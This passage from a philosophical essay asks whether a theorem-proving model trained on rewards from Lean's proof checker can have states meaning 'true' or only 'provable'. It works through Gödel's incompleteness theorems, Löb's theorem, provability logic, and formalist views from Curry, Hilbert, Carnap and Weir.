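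Many training programs also reward disproofs, so a model can learn to reject sentences as well as accept them. It earns a reward for rejecting φ only by proving ¬φ. This is a problem for the view that accepting φ means that φ is provable, because one might then expect rejecting φ to mean that φ is not provable. If Lean is Σ1-sound, Gödel's sentence G is not provable, but the model can't earn a reward for rejecting it, because ¬G is not provable either. "φ is false" fits the rewards better, because in a sound system every sentence with a disproof is false. A defender of the provability reading can reply that rejecting φ means that ¬φ is provable, which fits the rewards just as well but requires a separate account of the word "not".

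A model can also earn rewards by relying on a truth it could never prove. Ramsey's later work suggests how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he came to regard general beliefs as rules for judging particular cases. Believing that all humans are mortal partly means being ready to judge each human you meet to be mortal. Ramsey concluded that such beliefs are neither true nor false, but we can use his idea without accepting that conclusion.

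Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but Lean cannot prove it, and a model nevertheless treats it as true. The model's training task is to prove or disprove that 1,000 is the sum of two primes. Because it treats the conjecture as true, the model looks for two primes instead of a disproof. It finds 3 and 997, the kernel accepts the proof, and the model is rewarded. The same approach can work for any even number above 2 that is small enough to search. The conjecture's truth can explain these rewards, but its provability can't, because in this example it isn't provable.

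The defender could say that the model's state means only that Lean proves each particular case. But if Lean is consistent, this revised content is true for a Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, exactly when the sentence is true. The same holds for the twin prime conjecture if Lean is Σ1-sound, since each of its cases is a Σ1 sentence. It can fail for more complicated sentences, whose cases may be true but unprovable in Lean.

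## Negation, disjunction and regress: can "provable" replace "true"?

A prover works mostly on sentences built with words such as "not", "or" and "if". If a model's settled state about φ means "φ is provable in Lean", that reading must also work for these sentences. Lean's Gödel sentence G, which Lean proves equivalent to "G is not provable", is a good test. The table gives the verdict on a model that accepts each sentence, assuming that Lean is Σ1-sound.

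| Sentence accepted | Truth reading | Provability reading |
|---|---|---|
| G | right: G is true | wrong: Lean does not prove G |
| not G | wrong: G is true | wrong: Lean does not prove "not G" |
| G or not G | right: G is true | right: Lean proves "φ or not φ" for every φ |
| G is provable | wrong: G has no derivation | wrong: Lean does not prove that G has one |

The second row needs slightly more than Lean's consistency. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), the exact condition is that Lean stays consistent when we add Con(Lean) as an axiom. The last row follows from the second, because Lean proves that "G is provable" is equivalent to "not G".

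### "Or" and "not" without truth

On the truth reading, we can work out the third row from the first two. "A or B" is true if at least one of A and B is true, and "not A" is true if A isn't. The provability reading has no such rule for "or", since Lean proves "G or not G" but proves neither "G" nor "not G".

No rule can determine whether Lean proves an "or" statement just from whether it proves each half. Lean proves "G or not G" but neither half. It also proves neither half of "G or 0 = 1", but it doesn't prove the whole statement, because it refutes 0 = 1 and would then have a proof of G. "Not" has the same problem. Lean proves neither G nor 0 = 1, but it proves the negation of 0 = 1 and not the negation of G. "And" doesn't have this problem, because Lean proves "A and B" exactly when it proves both.

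"Provable" also behaves differently from "true" with "every" and "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a derivation of a contradiction, but does not prove that this holds of every number. Similarly, Lean proves that there is some number that is 0 if G holds and 1 if G does not, but it cannot prove this of 0 or of 1.

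A defender can reply that "provable" applies only to whole sentences. The model is then right about "G or not G" because Lean proves that sentence, even if it proves neither G nor "not G". This is less arbitrary than it may sound, because Lean's finitely described axioms and rules determine which of infinitely many sentences have derivations. They also explain why a model may infer B from "A or B" and "not A", since Lean proves B whenever it proves both premises.

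But the whole-sentence reading loses the usual explanation of why some proofs are convincing. Gauss made a conjecture about class numbers, which measure how far certain number systems are from having unique prime factorisation. In 1918 Edmund Landau published Erich Hecke's proof that the conjecture holds if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved that it also holds if the hypothesis is false. Together these results proved the conjecture, because the hypothesis is either true or false. Nobody at the time could have said that either the hypothesis or its negation was provable. On the whole-sentence reading, we can still say that the combined argument has a derivation, but that isn't why mathematicians found it convincing.

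The whole-sentence reading also weakens disagreement. If one model accepts A and another accepts "not A", one of them must be wrong on the truth reading, because of what "not" means. On the whole-sentence reading, both could be right if Lean were inconsistent.

Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, offers a more ambitious answer by explaining the logical words through inference alone. He takes a stock of rules for simple sentences and defines when it *supports* a more complex one. A stock supports "if A then B" when every larger stock that supports A also supports B. "Not A" means "if A, then a contradiction", and "A or B" means "not both not-A and not-B". If the language has an unlimited supply of unused names, a theory supports exactly the sentences it proves. It then supports "G or not G" without supporting either G or not-G alone, as in the table.

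In the ordinary language of arithmetic, which lacks those spare names, PA supports Con(PA) but does not prove it. Gheorghiu therefore distinguishes support from provability. Even where the two agree, his clause for "if" refers to every larger set of rules, so the meaning of a sentence depends on more than what one system proves. A prover does practice reasoning from added assumptions, because Lean proofs constantly introduce them, but it still does so within Lean's rules.

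### Gödel's translation of 1933

Intuitionists, followers of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, already held that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof. On their account, a proof of "φ or ψ" is a proof of φ or a proof of ψ, and a proof of "if φ then ψ" is a method for turning any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. In 1933 Gödel expressed this idea within ordinary logic by adding an operator for "it is provable that", now written □. Makarenko (2019), in *Intuitionistic Logic versus Classical Logic*, gives his translation, in which we translate the parts φ and ψ in the same way:

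| Intuitionistic sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ | φ and ψ |
| φ or ψ | □φ or □ψ |
| if φ then ψ | if □φ then □ψ |
| not φ | not □φ |

The operator obeys three laws and a rule, which together make up the logic that we now call S4:

- □φ → φ
- □φ → (□(φ → ψ) → □ψ)
- □φ → □□φ
- Rule: having proved φ, one may conclude □φ.

Gödel stated that the translation of every theorem of intuitionistic logic is a theorem of S4. He conjectured the converse, which J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski proved in 1948. "Provable" can therefore replace "true" in each part of a sentence, but "p or not p" then becomes "p is provable, or it is provable that p is not provable", which S4 does not prove in general. This suits intuitionists, who reject "p or not p" as a general law. Lean accepts it for every p, so the translation does not fit the proofs a model is rewarded for. Akbar Tabatabai (2017), in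 *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics*, shows that ordinary logic has no interpretation of this kind, even if we let □ refer to a whole series of systems.

Nor can □ mean "provable in T" for a fixed consistent system T that contains enough arithmetic. Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, gives the reason, which Gödel had already noticed:

```
1.  □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1      first law
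2.  ¬□(0 = 1)             from 1, since 0 ≠ 1
3.  □¬□(0 = 1)            from 2, by the rule
```

If □ means "provable in T", line 2 is Con(T) and line 3 means that T proves Con(T), which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem. As Makarenko explains, Gödel's operator has to mean provable by any correct means, whatever system they belong to. A reward from one checker cannot single out that wider notion.

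### Löb's theorem

The problem lies in the first law, "if φ is provable, then φ". By *Löb's theorem*, a system T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" if and only if T proves φ. The theorem came from Löb's 1955 answer to a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that, unlike G, is equivalent to its own provability.

To prove the theorem, suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. The diagonal lemma, which produced G, also gives a sentence K that T proves equivalent to Prov(K) → φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives φ from this with the derivability conditions D1 to D3, in essentially these steps:

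```
1.  K → (Prov(K) → φ)                      diagonal lemma
2.  Prov(K) → Prov(Prov(K) → φ)            from 1, by D1 and D2
3.  Prov(K) → (Prov(Prov(K)) → Prov(φ))    from 2, by D2
4.  Prov(K) → Prov(Prov(K))                D3
5.  Prov(K) → Prov(φ)                      from 3 and 4
6.  Prov(K) → φ                            from 5 and the assumption
7.  K                                      from 6, by the diagonal lemma
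8.  Prov(K)                                from 7, by D1
9.  φ                                      from 6 and 8
```

So T proves φ. This answers Henkin's question, because T proves that his sentence follows from its own provability and therefore proves the sentence. If φ is 0 = 1, the assumption amounts to Con(T), and we get the second incompleteness theorem again. Saitou and Noguchi have checked Löb's theorem in Lean.

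Goldbach's conjecture shows how restrictive the theorem is. Unless Lean can prove the conjecture, it needs the extra assumption that Lean is consistent to prove even "if Lean proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

### Why φ and "φ is provable" are not interchangeable

Someone who accepts only what T proves therefore cannot treat φ and "φ is provable in T" as interchangeable. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "φ is provable" to φ. The opposite step also fails, because if T proved "if G, then G is provable", it would also prove "not G", since G implies that G is not provable. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) studies an intuitionistic logic with the principle "if φ, then φ is provable". If T were an ordinary system with this principle, it would prove "if T is consistent, then T proves Con(T)". T can also prove the second incompleteness theorem,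 "if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T)", so it would prove its own inconsistency.

We would never notice the difference between φ and "φ is provable" by looking only at finished theorems. If T is Σ1-sound, it proves φ exactly when it proves "φ is provable", so a model could in principle earn rewards for both or for neither. The difference appears inside longer sentences. Lean proves "if G, then G is not provable". Replacing the first G with "G is provable" gives "if G is provable, then G is not provable", which is equivalent to G, so Lean cannot prove it. A model that freely swapped φ for "φ is provable" in its proofs would produce some that Lean rejects.

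Löb's theorem is about formal systems, so applying it to a model assumes that the model reasons only within T. A model that has learned from human mathematics might well believe, as many people do, that whatever Lean proves is true, although it could not earn a reward for proving this.

*Provability logic* studies which general laws hold when □ means "provable in T". Its main system, GL, replaces Gödel's first law with Löb's theorem in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that, among the laws about provability in PA that can be written with "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, GL contains exactly those that PA can prove. He also showed that adding □φ → φ, and dropping the rule that lets us put □ in front of any theorem, gives all the true laws of this kind. "If φ is provable in PA, then φ" is therefore a true law about PA that PA cannot prove for every φ.

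Albert Visser found the logic that results when "if" refers to provability in one fixed system. Noguchi (2026), in *Embeddings of Propositional Logics into the Provability Logics S and D*, gives Visser's translation, in which "if φ then ψ" means that the system proves that ψ follows from φ. Akbar Tabatabai points out that the law "if p, and if p then q, then q" then becomes something like "it is provable that whatever is provable is true". Löb's theorem rules that out, so this reading of "if" loses one of the most basic laws of reasoning.

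### The regress

The provability reading explains a state about φ in terms of whether φ has a derivation in T. But the claim that φ has a derivation is itself an arithmetic claim, Prov(φ), and we can ask what it means. If it means that some number actually codes a derivation, the account relies on arithmetic truth. If we apply the provability reading again, it means that T proves Prov(φ). That is another arithmetic claim, Prov(Prov(φ)), and we can ask the same question about it. Neither Gödel nor Löb gave this argument, although it depends on Gödel's discovery that arithmetic can express provability.

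If T is Σ1-sound, the claims in this series are all true or all false, as are the claims in the series "φ", "it is true that φ", "it is true that it is true that φ" and so on. The series about truth is harmless because φ has a meaning from the start, but in the series about provability each claim gets its meaning from the next one, and there is no last claim.

In a system that isn't Σ1-sound, it can also happen that the system proves a derivation exists when none does. If ZFC is consistent, ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) doesn't prove 0 = 1, but it does prove that it proves 0 = 1. "0 = 1 is provable in this system" is then false if it means that a derivation exists, but correct if it means only that the system proves one exists. A defender who wants the first reading has to rely on whether a derivation actually exists, which is a matter of arithmetic truth.

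### Ways to stop the regress

A defender could take Σ1 claims at face value and apply "provable" only to the rest. The regress then stops after one step, because Prov(φ) is a Σ1 claim. A good reason to treat Σ1 claims differently is that a finite calculation can confirm any true one. Provability also distributes over "or" for these claims, because if a Σ1-sound system proves a disjunction of two Σ1 sentences, at least one of them is true, so the system proves it.

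The provability logic D suits this position. As Noguchi describes it, D contains the laws of provability in PA that we can prove by adding to PA the assumption that every Σ1 sentence PA proves is true. One law of D is that if PA proves "φ is provable or ψ is provable", then PA proves φ or PA proves ψ. However, the added assumption goes beyond PA. Because 0 = 1 is a Σ1 sentence, the assumption implies Con(PA).

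It is also hard to take Σ1 claims at face value without doing the same for Π1 claims. On the provability reading, a model is wrong if it accepts a sentence that has no derivation. "φ has no derivation" is a Π1 claim, and when φ is G, it is equivalent to G. So a defender who takes "Lean does not prove G" at face value is already committed to the truth of G. The defender could refuse to take such denials at face value, but the argument from rewards relies on the premise that provability and truth differ, and the usual reason for accepting that premise is that sentences like G are true and have no derivation.

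The defender could adopt a mixed view, on which only more complicated sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture, mean "provable". This view is consistent, but each case of the conjecture is a Σ1 claim, so the defender has to explain how a model could understand every case but not the claim that they all hold. The defender could say that the general claim has no definite truth value, but that is a controversial view about arithmetic.

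Another way to stop the regress is to replace "φ has a derivation" with "d is a derivation of φ", where d is a particular text. Gödel suggested something similar in a 1938 lecture, but it wasn't published until 1995, and by then Artemov had developed a full logic of this kind. This replacement avoids the obstacle in Löb's theorem, because for any given d, T can prove "if d is a derivation of φ, then φ". If d is a derivation of φ, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it isn't, T proves that it isn't, and the conditional again follows.

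However, this is too specific as an account of a model's states. A model often relies on φ before it has found a derivation. Two models that proved the same theorem in different ways would also have beliefs about different texts. Saying instead that both believe some derivation exists brings back the Σ1 claim.

Akbar Tabatabai's solution is to use a different system for each layer of □. If every system proves that the one below it is sound, the series obeys the laws of S4, and Gödel's translation then gives intuitionistic logic. But a reward from Lean involves only one system. His construction also starts from a structure in which simple sentences are true or false, so it still relies on truth.

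Finally, a defender could say that the provability reading was never meant to replace truth. It says only that the model's state means "φ has a derivation", which we understand in the ordinary way. The regress doesn't affect this position. But the model then has beliefs whose truth depends on whether some number codes a derivation, a claim of the same form as "some number greater than 1 is both a square and a cube". If rewards from Lean can give a model beliefs about derivations, it is hard to see why they could never give it beliefs about squares and cubes. It doesn't help to say that derivations are strings of symbols, because we can also write numbers as strings of strokes.

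## The formalist reply that mathematical truth is provability

The argument that rewards from Lean can give a model only the content "provable in Lean" relies on Gödel's theorem to show that truth and provability differ. Formalists can challenge that step. If mathematical truth is provability, then a checker that rewards provable statements rewards exactly the true ones, and training on those rewards leaves out no truths. But formalists disagree about what provability is and how to treat a sentence that a system can neither prove nor refute.

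### Six versions of formalism

The crudest version of formalism compares mathematics to chess. The symbols mean nothing, and a proof is a series of legal moves. The logician Gottlob Frege attacked this view in 1903, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011), he badly misread the mathematicians he took to hold it. Frege objected that arithmetic is more than a game only because it has applications. He also distinguished a game from the theory of the game. Chess moves mean nothing, but the claim that no legal game ends with nine white pawns on the board is meaningful and true.

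Haskell Curry, of the Curry–Howard correspondence between statements and types that Lean uses, avoided Frege's second objection by treating the theory of the game as the whole of mathematics. For Curry, mathematics is the science of formal systems, and a basic statement of a system is true if the system proves it. In 1951, knowing Gödel's theorems, he concluded that no single system could contain all of mathematics.

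Deductivism is a similar view about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* defines it as the view that "2 is prime" should be understood as "the sentence '2 is prime' follows from the axioms of arithmetic". This extends the provability reading of a model's states to everyone who does mathematics. According to the entry, there are no obvious grounds for thinking people actually mean this when they speak, so a deductivist may prefer to offer it as an improvement on ordinary talk.

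Deductivism has trouble with assumptions. Many proofs begin with something like "Suppose m is an odd perfect number", and nobody has ruled out such a number. The deductivist can't read this as "Suppose the axioms prove that m is an odd perfect number", because the axioms contain no information about m in particular and so would have to prove that every number is an odd perfect number. The deductivist can instead treat the assumption as a temporary extra axiom. Another version of deductivism replaces "φ follows from the axioms" with "if the axioms hold, then φ". Because PA has infinitely many axioms, that sentence would be infinitely long. Any one proof uses only finitely many of them, but for an open conjecture nobody knows which ones to include.

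David Hilbert's 1921 programme divides mathematics into two parts. The *real* part deals with strings of strokes, like those in the small stroke system for addition, and anyone can check a statement such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 by looking at the strokes. The *ideal* part includes everything about infinite collections. On the usual reading of Hilbert, ideal sentences are tools for finding shorter proofs of real ones and have no meaning of their own. He wanted to prove, using only real methods, that these tools never lead to a false real statement.

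Rudolf Carnap held in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934) that mathematical truths follow from the rules people adopt for a language. He summed up his principle of tolerance as "In logic, there are no morals," meaning that people may adopt any rules they like, provided they state them clearly.

Alan Weir, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on formalism, defends a more recent version in *Truth through Proof* (2010). In his view, an actual written proof can make "sin²θ + cos²θ = 1" true, although the sentence is not about proofs. Similarly, where and when someone speaks can make "It's hot now" true, although the sentence mentions no place or date.

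Leaving aside the chess version, on which no sentence is true or false, the views treat an arithmetic sentence φ that is independent of a system T as follows:

| View | Verdict on φ |
|---|---|
| Curry | neither true nor false in T, but perhaps true in another system |
| Deductivism | false, and so is "not φ", because neither follows from the axioms |
| Hilbert | meaningful if it is a real statement, otherwise a tool with no truth value |
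| Carnap | true or false, because he allows rules that no checkable system can contain |
| Weir | no truth value in T, at least as a first approximation |

### Gödel's objection and three answers

The simplest objection to equating truth with provability uses G, the Gödel sentence of T:

```
1.  G is true.
2.  T does not prove G.
3.  So being true is different from being provable in T.
```

Both premises hold if T is consistent, and the conclusion follows because no condition can both hold and fail to hold of G.

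The philosopher Michael Resnik suggested that a deductivist could answer by asking how the objector knows that G is true. The objector's argument needs a premise, perhaps Con(T), the sentence that T is consistent. Adding that premise to T as an axiom gives a stronger system that proves G. So G is provable in another system, and the objector has not found a truth beyond all proof.

Resnik's answer works against someone who claims to see truths that no system could prove. But giving it means conceding that truth is not provability in T. The argument about rewards depends only on that point, since a model's rewards come from one system. It is also difficult to say which stronger system to choose, because if T is consistent, so is T with "not G" added. If, as Curry held, "all formal systems stand on a par", then G is true in one extension of T and false in another.

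A second answer is that G has no truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious problem, because mathematicians take it for granted that every precise arithmetic sentence is either true or false. The problem is easiest to see with Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is independent of Lean, it has no counterexample, because a counterexample would give a disproof in Lean. The formalist would then have to say that no even number violates the conjecture, but that it isn't true that every even number satisfies it. Even intuitionists would not accept this, because a computer can check each case.

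The third answer is that Gödel proved only the conditional "if T is consistent, then G". T proves this conditional too, so Gödel's argument by itself doesn't establish a truth that T can't prove. This is correct, but the formalist still can't stay neutral about whether T is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if truth were provability in such a system, 0 = 1 would be true. Anyone who offers provability in T as an account of truth therefore has to believe that T is consistent, and the conditional then commits them to G.

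### Wittgenstein's "notorious paragraph"

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned an earlier step, the reading of G as "G is not provable". His example was P, the Gödel sentence of the system in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. According to Lampert's *Wittgenstein's "notorious paragraph" about the Gödel Theorem*, Wittgenstein held that if somebody derived P or its negation in that system, we would have to stop interpreting P as "P is unprovable". Some commentators thought the remark showed he had misunderstood Gödel's proof.

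*A Note on Wittgenstein's "Notorious Paragraph" About the Gödel Theorem* (Floyd and Putnam, 2000) defends Wittgenstein. Suppose the system proves "not P" and is still consistent. It then proves that some number codes a derivation of P, but it also proves of each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not code one. The ordinary numbers cannot satisfy all these claims. So the system's term "natural number" must apply to something besides the ordinary numbers, and P can no longer mean what the usual translation says.

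ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) is such a system if ZFC is consistent. If a model trained with a checker for that system accepted "ZFC is inconsistent", Floyd and Putnam's point would suggest that the model was not wrong about ordinary numbers, because the sentence it accepted was not about them.

This doesn't rescue the claim that truth is provability. The point applies only to a system that refutes its own Gödel sentence, which Lean does not do if it is Σ1-sound. Plebani's *The Key Problems of KC* adds that the point is compatible with realism, the view that mathematics studies objects that exist independently of our thought and language. A realist can agree that a system which proves "not P" no longer describes the ordinary numbers. We can recognise the extra elements as extra only because we already have some idea of what the ordinary numbers are.

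### Consistency as a fact about strings

The formalist's belief that T is consistent leads to the most serious difficulty. A deductivist who explained "φ follows from the axioms" by the same method would start a regress about provability claims. To avoid this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises the deductivist to treat it as a plain fact whether a system proves a given sentence. The consistency of T is then a plain fact as well, since it means only that no string of symbols is a derivation of 0 = 1. The difficulty follows in three steps:

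1. Either some string is a derivation of 0 = 1 in T or none is, whatever T itself proves about the matter.
2. By Gödel's coding, no string is a derivation of 0 = 1 exactly when Con(T) is true.
3. If T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

So if T is consistent, Con(T) is a true arithmetic sentence that T does not prove. This argument starts from facts about strings that formalists themselves rely on, rather than from the simple objection's assumption that arithmetic sentences can be true without proof.

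A formalist might accept the claim about strings and still deny that the arithmetic sentence Con(T) has a truth value. Hilbert couldn't say this, because his numbers are strings. This position would be awkward for Curry too. The strings have to be abstract patterns rather than particular marks on paper, since most derivations are too long for anyone to write down, and there are infinitely many such patterns. The same coding represents these patterns as natural numbers, so it is hard to see why someone who accepts facts about all the patterns should doubt facts about all the numbers.

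In 1947 Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine tried to do without abstract patterns. They compared mathematical formulas to the beads of an abacus, which are useful but not true, and developed a theory of proof that mentions only actual marks. But if a proof has to be a physical object, "T is consistent" means only that nobody ever writes down a contradiction, which could be so even if T were inconsistent, provided that its shortest contradiction was too long to write. The philosopher Neil Tennant's example shows another cost:

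```
2^(2^(2^(2^(2^2)))) + 1 is prime
```

This sentence is short, and a computer with unlimited time and memory could settle it. But unless somebody finds a factor by luck, there may never be a written proof or disproof. On Goodman and Quine's view, the sentence would then be neither true nor false. Weir accepts that actual proofs make statements true, but he tries to avoid this result by allowing idealised proofs, including infinitely long ones, in the theory of proof itself.

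### Carnap's infinite rule

Carnap wanted every arithmetic sentence to be true or false by the rules of his language. He knew that Gödel had shown this to be impossible for rules that a computer can check, so he also used a rule that a computer cannot, now called the *ω-rule*:

```
φ(0),  φ(1),  φ(2),  ...
------------------------
  for every n, φ(n)
```

PA with the ω-rule proves every true arithmetic sentence and no false ones. For example, if PA is consistent, it proves of each particular number that the number does not code a derivation of PA's Gödel sentence G. One use of the ω-rule then gives G. Marschall, in *Carnap and Beth on the Limits of Tolerance*, explains that this doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because nobody can mechanically decide whether a step with infinitely many premises is correct. Gödel thought it "beyond dispute" that the rules had to be finite, but Carnap thought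 nothing prevented people from using the ω-rule in practice.

Lean's kernel could never check such a step. It could check at most a finite argument that all the premises hold, and that argument would have to come from a system with its own Gödelian limits. So although Carnap's version can count G as true, rewarding checked proofs cannot cover everything it counts as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that deductivists who add the ω-rule or appeal to "ideal" axioms have given up deductivism.

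The logician E. W. Beth raised a different worry about Carnap's rules. He imagined a reader of Carnap's book, called Carnap*, whose "numbers" include extra elements, one of which codes a contradiction in PA. For Carnap*, PA is inconsistent and already proves everything, so adding ¬Con(PA) changes nothing. Carnap and Carnap* could agree on the wording of the ω-rule but understand "0, 1, 2 and so on" differently. Marschall argues that commentators have underrated this objection. Carnap needed a language that was strong enough to define mathematical truth and that speakers could share, and Marschall thinks that no language can do both on Carnap's own terms.

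### Gödel's reply to Carnap

Between 1953 and 1959 Gödel drafted "Is Mathematics Syntax of Language?", a paper against Carnap's view that mathematical truths are conventions about symbols and have no content. He never published it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Philosophical Argument About the Content of Mathematics* describes his argument, which begins with applied mathematics.

Engineers combine mathematics with the laws of elasticity to work out how much weight a bridge can carry. If mathematics is only a set of conventions, adding it to those laws should never yield a false prediction that the laws alone did not imply. Inconsistent conventions would yield such predictions, because they imply every sentence, including every possible answer about the bridge. So anyone who holds that mathematics has no content needs a reason to think the conventions are consistent. The second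 incompleteness theorem rules out proving this from the conventions alone. A proof has to use other mathematics, which Gödel thought would need to be about as powerful as the mathematics it was meant to justify. Treating that other mathematics as empty convention would raise the same question about its consistency.

One way out, which Gödel noticed but didn't recommend here, is to believe that the rules are consistent because nobody has yet found a contradiction. That is a sensible reason to trust Lean, but it treats Lean's consistency as a fact we can have evidence for, not as a convention.

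The philosopher Warren Goldfarb defended Carnap by arguing that Gödel assumes we can tell which sentences are about the world before choosing a language, whereas Carnap thought the distinction between convention and fact depends on the language. Carnap also had no objection to proving a system consistent in a stronger one, because he was no longer trying to give mathematics a secure foundation.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weir replies that even a tolerant Carnap needs to know which conventions are safe to use. Suppose we adopted the rule that the number of things of some kind is 0 when there is exactly one of them and 1 when there are none, and kept the rest of arithmetic. Anyone who used this system to design a bridge would soon run into problems. To be confident that our actual conventions are better, we need a result about them that is true, not merely a string we can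 derive in some system.

Gödel's argument is strong against anyone who uses conventions to show that there are no mathematical facts. It is weaker against Carnap as Goldfarb reads him, because on that reading Carnap doesn't try to explain mathematical truth in terms of something simpler. Even so, Carnap's view doesn't support the formalist reply about models, because in a language with his rules, if Lean is consistent, Con(Lean) is true and Lean cannot prove it, as the objector says.

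### Detlefsen's defence of Hilbert

Hilbert's later programme did not equate the truth of real statements with provability in a system, so the three-line objection misses it. The incompleteness theorems threaten it differently. Gödel announced the first in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon wrote to him with the second, which Gödel had by then found himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, almost everyone since about 1934 has agreed that PA can express the real methods of proof that Hilbert's school had been using. If so, the second theorem implies that those methods cannot prove the consistency of PA, let alone of the rest of mathematics.

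The logician Craig Smoryński argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is enough to defeat Hilbert's programme. Let S be a system for real mathematics and T a system for ideal mathematics. The Gödel sentence of S is a real statement that T proves and S does not. Smoryński took Hilbert's programme to rule out ideal mathematics proving real statements that real mathematics cannot.

Detlefsen (1990), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Hilbert's Program Using Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem*, replied that this is too much to require of ideal mathematics, which is a tool for reaching the results of real methods more quickly. Real methods do not reach the Gödel sentence, so ideal mathematics need not prove it. If it does prove it, no harm results, because real methods don't decide the sentence and so cannot contradict the proof. Hilbert needs only that ideal mathematics never contradict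 real methods on a statement they settle.

This seems right, but someone still has to show that ideal mathematics meets the weaker requirement, and the second theorem is the obstacle to showing it. Detlefsen suggested building consistency into the definition of a proof. In one kind of system, based on Rosser's work, all candidate proofs are put in a fixed order, and a candidate counts as a proof only if its conclusion doesn't conflict with that of any earlier candidate. Such systems can fail to meet the conditions that the second theorem requires. Detlefsen regarded it as an open question whether the theorem applies to Hilbert's programme.

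The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hilbert would probably not have accepted such an unusual notion of proof. Such a notion would also be useless for a real checker, because the kernel would have to check every candidate earlier in the order before accepting a proof. There are only finitely many, but for any interesting theorem the search would never finish in practice.

Detlefsen's first reply explains better than Curry's why a prover trained on Lean might not be missing anything important. A tool can be good without ever proving Con(Lean). If Lean is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, so someone who uses Lean in Hilbert's spirit can rely on its theorems about factorials or Fermat's equation without believing in inaccessible cardinals.

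### AI proofs and formalism in 2026

The AI proofs of 2026 have revived discussion of some of these ideas among mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *The Second Crisis of Mathematics* (2026), an essay by Anton Steinfadt, compares the present with the dispute over the foundations of mathematics between about 1903 and 1930. Mathematicians responded to that earlier crisis by stating exact rules for proofs, which later made it possible for machines to check proofs and eventually to find them. In Steinfadt's view, the solution to the first crisis helped cause the second, which is mainly about what is left for mathematicians to do.

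*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) starts from Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians adopted the definition and liked to boast that their proofs were therefore absolute. Nesterov calls this "merely a convenient lie", since he knows of nobody who has submitted an article with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system. He also compares proofs with software, pointing out that people accept a chess-playing neural network as a program although nobody can explain its moves by looking at the numbers inside it.

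The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a proof by Hilbert's definition, even if no human ever follows it. But this is formalism about proof, and it leaves open what truth is. One can regard a Lean derivation as the best possible evidence for the Riemann hypothesis and still think the hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function. The people who checked the proof seem to have thought so, because they began by asking whether the Lean statement expressed what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

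### What a formalist can claim about a model

If deductivism is correct, a model's state about φ may well mean "φ is provable", but so does a mathematician's belief, so the argument from checker rewards would not show any special limit on what models can mean. Weir's version supports the provability reading even less. On his view, proofs make mathematical sentences true but are not part of what those sentences mean, so a model trained on Lean could have a state that simply means φ.

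None of these versions shows that a checker rewards every arithmetic truth. The most defensible one, which is close to Hilbert's, treats claims about strings and derivations as true or false and theories of large infinite sets as tools. But some claims about derivations are equivalent to claims about numbers. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number n, there is a pair of twin primes above n. For each particular n, this is a Σ1 claim, which even the weak system Q proves if and only if it is true. The conjecture is therefore true if and only if every sentence in a certain infinite list has a derivation in Q. A formalist who thinks there is always a fact about whether every sentence in such a list has a derivation should also think there is a fact about whether the conjecture is true.

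Such a formalist can say, however, that with axioms about inaccessible cardinals, a model can be right or wrong only about what follows from them. The formalist can't say the same about Con(Lean), the statement that Lean is consistent. A model that accepts Con(Lean) is right if no derivation in Lean ends in a contradiction. But in that case a correctly working Lean kernel would accept no proof of Con(Lean), so the model could not be rewarded for one.

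## Does arithmetic have one definite truth?

If Lean is consistent, then Con(Lean) is true and Lean cannot prove it. Calling Con(Lean) true assumes that arithmetic sentences are true or false of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever any system proves. A sentence is *determinate* if it has a definite truth value, whether or not anyone can find it. Mathematicians take for granted that every arithmetic sentence is determinate, but it is hard to explain why, because other structures obey the same axioms as the natural numbers.

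### An infinitely long "derivation"

Suppose PA is consistent. Then it stays consistent when we add ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, for the same reason that ZFC does when we add ¬Con(ZFC). PA uses *first-order logic*, which has variables for numbers but not for collections of numbers. Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of first-order axioms holds in some structure. Logicians call such a structure a *model* of the axioms, in a sense unrelated to language models. So PA has a model in which the statement "some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1" also holds.

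This structure starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of these numbers codes a derivation of 0 = 1, and PA proves this for each one. So the element c that does code one must be an extra element, larger than all the ordinary numbers. Its successor c + 1 and its predecessors c − 1, c − 2 and so on are extra elements too. A structure with such elements is *nonstandard*.

If we decode c in the usual way, we get something like a text whose last line is 0 = 1. It has a first and a last character, but infinitely many in between. At least one of its "axioms" must also be infinitely long, because PA can prove that any finite selection of its real axioms is consistent.

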